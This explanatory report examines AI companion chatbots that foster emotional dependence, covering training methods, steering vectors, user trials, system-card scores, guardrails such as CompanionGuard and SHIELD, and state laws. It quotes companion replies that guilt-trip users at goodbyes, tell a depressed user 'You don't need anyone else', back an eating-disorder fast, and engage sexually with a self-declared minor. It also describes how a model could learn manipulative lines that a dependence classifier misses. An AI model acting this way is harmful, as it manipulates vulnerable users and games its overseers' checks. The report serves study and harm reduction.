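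Both replies are affectionate and draw on what the user has said before. The first makes the user feel guilty about leaving and sets the character against a relative, while the second accepts the goodbye and helps the visit go well. The two replies in each pair need to be equally warm. If every rejected reply were loving and every preferred one were formal, the model would mostly learn to be cold, which is what upset Replika's users in 2023.

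Developers can train on the pairs directly, using a method called direct preference optimisation. For a conversation h, a preferred reply r₊ and a rejected reply r₋, training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(r₊|h) / π₀(r₊|h) ) − log( π(r₋|h) / π₀(r₋|h) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the original. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. After training on thousands of varied pairs, the model should also handle goodbyes that weren't in the training data.

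Language models can write most of this data. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had three models generate 5,510 test cases and a fourth grade them, then kept the 89% that scored well. Each pair contrasted a relationship-seeking reply, which presents the AI as a social being and tries to build a bond, with a relationship-avoiding one. They made the relationship-seeking reply the target because they wanted to study its effects, but a developer could make the relationship-avoiding reply the target instead.

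They also branched longer conversations at each of the model's turns, so that some examples followed a relationship-seeking reply and others a relationship-avoiding one. A companion app would need similar examples because its characters may already have sent a user hundreds of clingy messages. A model trained to say goodbye politely only in conversations that were already polite may well stay clingy in these.

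### A penalty in the reward

A company that already scores replies with a reward model can subtract a penalty from the score:

R′(r) = R(r) − w × D(r).

R(r) is the existing score for a reply r, such as the chance that the user writes back. D(r) estimates how strongly the reply encourages dependence, and the weight w sets how much D(r) counts.

The weight on the dependence penalty can change which message the model prefers. Suppose a plea to stay ten more minutes has an engagement score of 0.8 and a dependence score of 0.9, while a plain good-night has 0.5 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.25, the plea still scores higher, at 0.575 to 0.475, so a company could truthfully announce that it penalises dependence and go on sending the plea. With a weight of 0.5, the good-night scores higher, at 0.45 to 0.35.

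It is harder to decide what D should measure. The table gives three possibilities.

| Possible measure of dependence | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's estimate that a reply is manipulative | Covers every reply immediately | Misses hooks that sound like ordinary chat |
| Messages the user sends after first saying goodbye | Cheap to count | Also counts people enjoying one last joke |
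| Users' answers about sleep, friends and failed attempts to cut down | Closest to actual dependence | Arrives weeks later, and only from those who answer |

The classifier is the easiest to build, since raters in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues readily agreed on which goodbyes were manipulative. But a model that learns to avoid a penalty will also learn manipulative tactics that the classifier misses. It might stop begging users to stay and instead say "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective line that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

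Survey answers measure the harm more directly but are hard to trace to particular replies. A user who reports losing sleep in March may have received 5,000 messages since January, most of which probably didn't affect their sleep. The company could instead randomly assign users to different versions of the model, survey them after two months and keep the version whose users were doing best. That would take longer than the seven-day tests Meta runs on its AI characters, but it would measure the effect on users' well-being.

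Lowering the reward whenever a user seems dependent can also go wrong, because a character could raise its score by driving lonely people away. If the classifier used to detect dependence learned to associate it with grief or loneliness, characters could also learn to change the subject when someone mentions either. To avoid both problems, the penalty should apply to what the character does, such as discouraging the user from seeing a friend, and the training data should include many good replies to very unhappy people.

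### Steering vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the conversation so far. A steering vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to one trait. Adding it strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait, without any change to the model's parameters:

a′ = a + λv,

where a is the activations at one layer, v is the vector and λ is the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

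Kirk and colleagues learned their vector from the preference pairs. During training, they randomly added or subtracted the vector, and adjusted it to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added and the relationship-avoiding reply more likely when subtracted. They trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and chose the one that best changed the model's manner while keeping its text coherent. The chosen vector acts on layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter version.

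A simpler approach is to instruct a model to be less clingy, but users can often talk it out of such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the prompted models' scores for relationship-seeking moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25. This stability would help when a user begs a character to be possessive, but it is an awkward fit for apps that invite users to write a character's personality.

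Steering also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. A less relationship-seeking companion might therefore be less likely to tell a teenager that a parent's time limit is abuse, as one Texas family alleged a Character.AI chatbot did.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which a company has if it runs its own model or an open one, as Character.AI reportedly did. But the vector that Kirk and colleagues built covers humour, personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. Subtracting it might therefore remove jokes as well as guilt trips. A company would do better to train a narrower vector on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they discourage the user from leaving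 or from seeing other people.

### How the Kirk trial worked

Kirk and colleagues used the same vector to test whether a model's manner affects attachment. They recruited 3,534 British adults for two studies between April and June 2025. In the larger study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the steered Llama model every weekday for four weeks, usually for 5 to 10 minutes. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

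The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model with one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), which participants could not change. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed their own emotional life or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations or started afresh each day. A total of 1,820 people stayed until the final session.

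The trial drew on a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure people get from something, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, as when someone no longer enjoys scrolling through a feed but still picks up the phone. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each chat how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, by asking participants each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

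### Appeal faded while attachment remained

The table compares participants whose model had a positive strength with those whose model had a negative one. It leaves out the unsteered model, so the differences are larger than a company should expect from a small adjustment to its usual model. The ratings use 100-point scales, and every row except the last shows averages over the month.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
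|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, at the end | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time and the others more engaging, at about the same rate. If both trends had continued linearly, the gap would have closed after about twelve more sessions. The trends may well have levelled off first, but a company that collects ratings only after a first chat will overestimate how much its regular users value this behaviour.

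Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all strengths, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the relationship-seeking models. Distress rose faster with these models, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of strength, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence for an overall difference in distress is therefore stronger than the evidence that liking and wanting moved further apart.

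Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend and found that for 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, which they call a signal of dependency formation. Relationship-seeking models produced about one extra case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model. But not all of the 23% were dependent. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose liking fell slightly while their distress rose slightly. It also doesn't consider whether people had tried to stop or had neglected anything else.

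The study also gave some evidence beyond ratings. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. Although this took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of chats as after one session. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so part of that difference could come from who joined each one.

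### More warmth did not always mean more attachment

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a strength of +0.5. At +1, the model's displays of emotion and claims to have lived a human life seem to have put people off. Making an extremely effusive character slightly calmer could therefore increase attachment, so a company has to measure the effect of each change.

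Among people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for models at other strengths. This again suggests that developers should train characters to say goodbye warmly.

Reliance depended on the topic of conversation as well as the model's manner. People who discussed their emotions relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, a difference about three times the effect of relationship-seeking behaviour. The measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, which is natural when people discuss their own lives and is not necessarily harmful. Still, a companion app that changed only its characters' manner would probably leave much of this reliance in place.

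Participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had no clear effect on how appealing they found it and only slightly increased how much they saw it as a friend. Removing a companion's memory would upset many users and, on this evidence, do little to reduce attachment.

### No lasting benefit to well-being

Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood during a chat than relationship-avoiding ones did, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on emotional health (measures such as anxiety, depression and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial probably would have detected even a modest average benefit or harm.

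People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, whereas those who discussed politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may have replaced something more useful rather than caused harm. This is plausible but relies on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies.

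These results weaken the argument that training models to be less relationship-seeking would take away something that was helping lonely people. But an average can hide a minority who benefit, and a month may be too short for benefits or harms to appear.

### Paid participants and short sessions

Unlike companion apps, the trial paid people to chat. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so even someone who disliked a model and rated it badly had a reason to come back the next day. The trial could therefore measure how people felt about the models but not whether they would have stayed as customers.

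The sessions were also short, at five to ten minutes each, while the average Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the service. Participants were all adults who chose topics from a menu, and none had spent a year building a character they loved. The trial probably understates the effect on the heaviest users of companion apps, though it may overstate the effect on people who would have lost interest after three days without being paid.

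Each participant's character also stayed at the same strength throughout the trial. A company could lower a character's strength in small steps over several months to avoid shocking existing users, but the trial did not test whether people would notice or mind.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with ChatGPT, run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Unlike the Kirk trial, this one included a scale for emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

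People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of each. This fits the worry that heavy use does harm, but the researchers didn't assign people to longer or shorter chats. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both declines.

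Among people with equal daily use, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. This does not fit a simple rule that warmer AI makes people more dependent. But people with the engaging voice also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect the voice had by making them talk more, and the people compared may also differ in other ways. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether adding such a voice to an app would reduce dependence overall.

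The two trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found slightly lower dependence with personal conversations than with free conversation, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance. But people in Fang's comparison group could still choose to talk about their feelings, while those in Kirk's were debating subjects such as transport policy. The trials also measured different outcomes, since acting on a chatbot's advice is not the same as being distressed without it.

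The Kirk trial gives better evidence about training because it changed the model's behaviour directly, in measured steps. The ChatGPT trial is more useful for its dependence scale and its finding that people who had already used companion chatbots became more dependent than others. Its participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Neither trial covers someone who talks to a character for hours a night.

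### What OpenAI has published

General assistants have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Relationship-seeking scores rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched their own model at a strength of 0.28, not far below the strength at which attachment peaked.

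In 2025, OpenAI began to train against part of this tendency, which it called "emotional reliance". According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. The company estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users mentioned in *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*.

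OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first results. In difficult conversations, 50.7% of replies from the August version of ChatGPT's default model complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 97.6% from the 3 October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low and almost any change to the model might have improved it somewhat, but a 47-point improvement is too large to dismiss.

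OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had earlier credited GPT-5 with "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may be true of ordinary conversations, but GPT-5 failed half of the hard cases in the test above.

OpenAI later added tests in which another model simulates a deliberately difficult user and responds to what the assistant writes, so a conversation can get worse over many messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) defines each score as the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. The table combines the emotional reliance results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Thinking models reason at length before they answer, and Instant models reply quickly.

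| Generation | Thinking model | Instant model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | – | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 96.3% |

The Thinking models improved greatly and then levelled off. The newest Instant model in the table did worse than its predecessor, and violations rose from 5 to 37 per thousand messages. OpenAI says the increase was not statistically significant and that it saw no rise in bad replies when it tested the model with live users. But if a sevenfold increase is not significant, the test is too small or too noisy to detect modest changes in either direction.

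A high score per message can also hide how often long conversations contain a violation. If 98.1% of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 30 replies has a 44% chance of containing at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure. Ordinary users are also much less difficult than the simulated ones.

Newer models have apparently improved again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better on emotional reliance than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. The training aims to keep the model from encouraging "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Under stricter post-training rules for users OpenAI believes are under 18, the model should refuse romantic role-play, avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and encourage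 teenagers who seem to need support to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people.

OpenAI's system cards describe the goals and the scores in more detail than the training. Another developer could copy the rule against exclusive relationships but would have to write its own examples and choose its own rewards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that the tests behind these scores check whether a reply broke the policy, not whether it helped or harmed the person. A bland refusal to discuss someone's loneliness might pass even though it wouldn't help the user, who might go to a companion app instead.

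### Could companion companies do the same?

A companion app would need different rules from ChatGPT's because its characters tell love stories, and a user may want a jealous vampire. The vampire can resent a rival in the story without harming the user. But if it resents the user's real friend, or sulks when the user has to get up for work, the jealousy is no longer just part of the story. Preference pairs could teach a model this difference by including many scenes in which jealousy between characters is fine, alongside scenes in which a character directs it at the user's own life. Some cases will be unclear, especially when users play themselves.

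Companion companies have said much less than OpenAI about this kind of training. In describing how they train their models, Chai, Luka and Character.AI have not mentioned a penalty for dependence or examples of how to accept a goodbye. Character.AI's promised AI Safety Lab is meant to work with other organisations on safety alignment for AI entertainment, according to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*. The lab's work could cover dependence, but the announcement did not describe a training method.

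A company may train against dependence without publishing anything, which might help explain why Chai's app responds manipulatively to goodbyes comparatively rarely. Any company that has done this training could easily show the result by sending the same goodbye to its old and new models a thousand times and publishing how often each model's replies pressured the user to stay.

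## Outside tests of companion apps and the guardrails built on them

Companion app companies rarely publish tests of how their characters treat vulnerable users, so outside researchers run their own. Because these researchers cannot inspect an app's model, instructions or filters, they send it messages and study the replies.

Many of these researchers use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person with a vulnerability such as depression. They tell it what to bring up, and it chats with the app for several turns, adapting to each reply. Human raters or another language model then grade the app's replies against written definitions of harm. This lets researchers repeat a risky conversation hundreds of times without endangering anyone. The choice of simulated user matters because *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that language models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable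 people.

### Nine simulated users on Replika and Character.AI

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika in this way and then repeated the test on Character.AI. They created nine personas: one man and one woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder), and a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable.

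Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas, partly because it rarely refused sensitive topics. Each persona first spent 40 exchanges getting to know its Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, since the app may treat new accounts differently. It then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns each, four written for its own type and five shared by all the personas, for a total of 25 different scenarios across the personas. Another model checked each message before it was sent, and about a quarter of the time flagged it for rewriting because it had strayed from the persona or scenario.

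OpenAI's GPT-5 classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, meaning they encouraged or normalised something dangerous or otherwise undermined safety. (The paper's breakdown by persona adds up to about 14%.) The rate varied widely between scenarios, as this selection shows.

| Persona and scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: plans extreme exercise after a meal | 62.5% |
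| PTSD: drinks every night to cope with flashbacks | 56.2% |
| All: brings a knife into sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: wants to withdraw from friends | 46.9% |
| Incel: imagines violent revenge | 31.2% |
| All: has feelings for Replika despite having a partner | 12.5% |
| Depression: wonders whether anyone would miss them | 6.2% |
| Depression: thinks others would be better off without them | 0% |

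Replika responded much better to suicidal thoughts than to withdrawal from friends. When a depressed persona wanted to withdraw from other people, one reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." This result is the most relevant to dependence, and it fits the history of the companies' safeguards, which mostly target crises and forbidden content. But it is based on only about 30 replies to two personas, which is too few for a precise percentage.

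On Character.AI, 35.7% of the 1,586 replies to the same personas were harmful. When a persona had just announced a risky intention, such as cutting deeper that night, 60.3% of Character.AI's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 71.8% of Replika's. Character.AI's higher overall rate probably has more to do with its replies to harmful beliefs, such as "I'm worthless". When personas expressed these, 34.6% of its supportive replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's.

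The Character.AI test covers only two of the service's millions of characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". The researchers chose these two because they considered them neutral, and avoided others such as "Toxic Girlfriend", so some users presumably get much worse replies than those in the test.

GPT-5's grading is another weakness. Its grades matched human judgement on 86.8% of a sample of 250 Replika replies, but if about 15% of that sample was harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched about 85% of the time. The overall rates are therefore rough, although the large gaps between scenarios probably reflect real differences.

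### Harm from supportive replies

Replika's replies were almost never hostile. About 91% of them supported the persona or mirrored what the persona had said, and the most common emotions in them were curiosity and caring. Of the 152 replies that did something else, such as changing the subject or setting a limit, two were harmful.

Mirroring means reflecting someone's feelings back with approval, which can comfort a user whose dog has just died. In the test, however, a persona with an eating disorder expressed guilt about a meal and asked for help eating nothing the next day. Replika promised to support the persona "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". A filter for insults, threats or sexual language would let this reply through. A company that rewards continued conversation might even reinforce such replies, because warm agreement encourages users to send another message.

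The contrast between mirroring and other replies is partly true by definition, because a reply that refuses to help with a dangerous plan counts as setting a boundary, and graders will hardly ever call it harmful. So the finding doesn't show that caring language is dangerous in itself. The problem is agreeing when the character should refuse, and a character could kindly refuse to encourage a fast. Juneja and Lomidze suggest using the harmful replies as rejected examples in preference training, which could teach a model to refuse in this way.

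### Common Sense Media's assessment

Human testers can find faults that a text-only simulation misses. For its April 2025 rating of Character.AI, Common Sense Media consulted mental-health specialists at Stanford and set up accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. Its testers tried to provoke sexual advances, violence, manipulation, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, among other things.

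The app refused many text prompts from teen accounts, but some testers found that the protections for teenagers seemed to disappear in voice conversations. In one, a character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had said they were 14. The assessment gives examples rather than failure rates, so it shows that serious failures were easy to find but not how often teenagers encountered them.

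Common Sense Media also rated Replika and Nomi. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it asks for scrutiny of "relational manipulation and emotional dependency, not just the topics companions will discuss". Character.AI later banned open-ended chat for minors, but slides that mention the ban, by Robb, a researcher on the organisation's teen survey, still list Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as "Unacceptable" for under-18s.

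### CompanionSafe's test

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used models' failures on a safety test to train a guardrail, a separate model that checks a character's replies. They tested ten general language models playing companions, rather than finished apps. The test has 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a character suited to that user and a situation meant to provoke one of 13 harms. Nine of the harms also appear in other safety tests, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. The other four concern the relationship: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

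The simulated user keeps pressing when the character deflects, and nothing indicates to the character's model that this is a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with human graders on a sample. Across the ten models, the harm in question appeared in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. Only 16.4% of the failed seven-turn conversations failed at the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed most of them.

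A longer conversation has more replies that could go wrong, so this result does not mean that characters became more dangerous as they talked. If every reply had carried the same independent risk as the first, more than 40% of the seven-turn conversations would have failed.

The failure rates also depend on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison, 5.1% of conversations failed when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% failed when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The researchers chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures. That is sensible for finding faults, but it means the rates don't estimate what ordinary users experience.

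Two of the relationship harms can increase dependence. Control includes restricting the user's other relationships, and manipulation includes guilt and tests of loyalty. But none of the 13 categories covers dependence itself, and the other two relationship harms, infidelity and disregard, could conflict with reducing it. A character fails on infidelity if it expresses love for someone else, and on disregard if it dismisses the significance of its relationship with the user. A company that trained its models to avoid these two harms might make its companions more devoted.

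### What the guardrails catch and what they cost

Liao and colleagues built their guardrail, CompanionGuard, by training Llama Guard 3, an open safety model from Meta, on 16,846 examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". To make the examples, they found the first harmful reply in each failed conversation. They labeled the conversation up to and including that reply "unsafe", and the same conversation cut off one reply earlier "safe". The two versions differ by a single exchange, which helps the guardrail learn what went wrong.

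On 857 new examples, CompanionGuard detected about 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. A version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 46% of the safe ones. CompanionGuard detected control well, manipulation less well and disregard poorly.

So many false alarms would be a serious problem in a live app. If 5% of a character's replies were unsafe, then out of 1,000 replies the guardrail would catch 37 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 257 of the 950 safe ones, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. Relaxed conversations might trigger fewer false alarms, because the safe examples in the test came from conversations that were about to go wrong. But CompanionGuard did worse on real companion chats. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 77 out of 100 on the team's own test but 59 and 42 on two collections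 of real conversations.

Liao and colleagues tested only whether the guardrail detects unsafe replies. They did not connect it to a live character, so it is unknown how much the guardrail would reduce harm or make the character seem colder.

Tests of SHIELD, an earlier guardrail, give a rough idea of how much harm such a system might prevent. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen et al., 2025) describes SHIELD as a set of instructions that make an existing language model supervise another one. It checks for five problems, including over-attachment, manipulation and encouragement to withdraw from people. The team gave 100 prompts to each of five general models, and 12.9% of the replies were concerning. With SHIELD, only 5.2% of replies were both concerning and unflagged, but it wrongly flagged 5.1% of the acceptable ones. Used in the same role,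 Llama Guard 4, a general safety model, caught none of the concerning replies, which suggests that ordinary filters are a poor substitute.

SHIELD responds to a bad reply with a warning, so a reply counts as dealt with in these figures once it has a warning. The team did not test whether users would pay attention to the warnings. It also used only single exchanges, and one person graded all the replies.

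The downside for users depends on what an app does after flagging a reply. If it substitutes a stock refusal, an attached user may feel rejected, as Replika's users did in 2023. The app could instead draft several replies and send the best one that passes. The user might then notice only a delay, but the company would pay for the extra drafts. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that a guardrail that noticeably slows conversation may be switched off.

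Neither team measured whether the characters became less warm, and automated graders may not measure this well. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a test with simulated users in distress, model graders' ratings agreed well with people's on safety but only moderately on empathy. A company that relied on such graders could make its characters safer without noticing that they had also become colder.

### Telling reliance from overreliance

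The tests so far grade what the character writes. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of trouble in what users write, analysing 114 real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They define reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They recorded harm separately so that affection or frequent use alone would not count as harm.

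The team drew on earlier research to list 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance. Three to five people read each conversation, and the team kept a label only if a majority agreed. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but harm linked to the AI appeared in only 12 (10.5%). The table shows eight of the behaviours.

| What the user does | Conversations (of 114) |
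|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shares details of private life | 35 |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 22 |
| Depends on the AI for comfort | 16 |
| Lets the AI judge emotional matters | 13 |
| Describes the AI as uniquely able to meet their needs | 5 |
| Feels no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 |

Many contented users show the two most common behaviours, and the clearest signs of dependence were rare, so the 63.2% figure is not a rate of dependence. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages with any of these behaviours, so most of the evidence comes from a few users.

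The team then tried to detect each behaviour automatically with three open language models, which it ran locally to protect the users' privacy. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the team's standard for accuracy. No set-up found a single case of the other two, feeling no need for other people and returning compulsively, which are the closest to emotional dependence. There were only six cases to find, five of one behaviour and one of the other, so more data might help. But compulsive use is probably easier to see in login times than in chat text.

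Even the 12 successes may look better than they would in practice. The team counted the best of many set-ups for each behaviour, and one in five test messages showed the behaviour, far more than in ordinary chat. The team also left out 41 transcripts containing only role-played stories, because a character's despair may not be the user's own, but a detector for Character.AI would have to handle many such stories.

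The study is only weak evidence that overreliance causes harm. Its list of harms includes "dependency", which naturally tends to appear alongside emotional dependence on the AI. Some of the sadness and anger in the other cases may have come from the problems that led people to the app.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest mild responses that fit each pattern of use. If a user keeps asking the AI to judge their relationships, it could ask what they think before giving an opinion. If they start to treat it as their only support, it could encourage them to consider other people. The researchers want stronger evidence before more intrusive steps, because a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that someone finds helpful. Signals that identify the most dependent users would also identify those most likely to keep paying, and the researchers worry about surveillance because a company could use these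 signals to increase engagement.

### What short tests miss

Dependence develops over weeks, but CompanionSafe's longest conversations last seven turns. Real transcripts don't always cover much more time. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 63 people's chats had usable timestamps, and half of those people had donated a history that spanned a few hours or less.

Some of the most troubling companion behaviour is harmless when it happens only occasionally. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a user describes saying good morning to her companion and telling him she loved him, after which he repeatedly asked whether she meant it. A grader who saw the question once would probably find it sweet. If a companion asks it every morning, the user may start to feel responsible for the character's happiness and find it harder to leave.

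Longer simulations can reveal such patterns. *SimAI* (2026) describes prolonged conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three general models. It is unclear whether the findings apply to real people. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that no clear standard exists for a realistic simulated user, and that simulated users may reproduce stereotypes instead of the complexity of real people.

A simulated user also can't lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so a test can show that a character discourages someone from going out, but not whether a real person would have stayed at home. Some users will laugh off a clingy reply, and others may become dependent even if the character never sends a harmful one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) therefore treats results from simulated conversations as a minimum level of risk, not as predictions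 about individuals.

A better test would follow the same account for a month. The simulated user could mention plans with friends, try to cut down to ten minutes a day and disappear for a week, while researchers recorded how the character responded each time. Outsiders could do this now, but only the companies could run a randomised trial on heavy users to check whether fewer people become dependent on characters that score better.

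## What laws and regulators require of companion services

The first American laws on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, dealt mainly with warnings and suicide prevention. Newer laws also restrict how a chatbot may bond with a child, but they do little to stop companies from encouraging dependence in adults.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York then each passed a second, stricter law. The table compares their four laws with the GUARD Act, the most prominent federal bill.

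| Law | Start date | Who it protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | All users | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
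| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Minors | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; harmed children can also sue |
| GUARD Act | Not yet law | Mainly minors | Includes criminal penalties |

These laws cover more than apps sold for companionship. California's definition includes any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. That probably includes some general assistants, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

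### Notices and break reminders

All twelve states require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to notify users at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The law applies to adults as well as children.

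California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to notify adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. Companies must also give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Some other states require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

New York's three-hour interval between notices is too long to interrupt most heavy use, although officials, in an announcement carried by Flack Broadcasting, presented the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use". The average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service, so would normally never reach the second notice.

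There is very little evidence that these notices change behaviour. Separation distress rose in the trial by Kirk and colleagues even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. Most dependent users learn nothing new from a notice, just as they learn nothing new from Character.AI's disclaimer. A break reminder at least suggests doing something else, though Character.AI never published a test of its hourly reminder.

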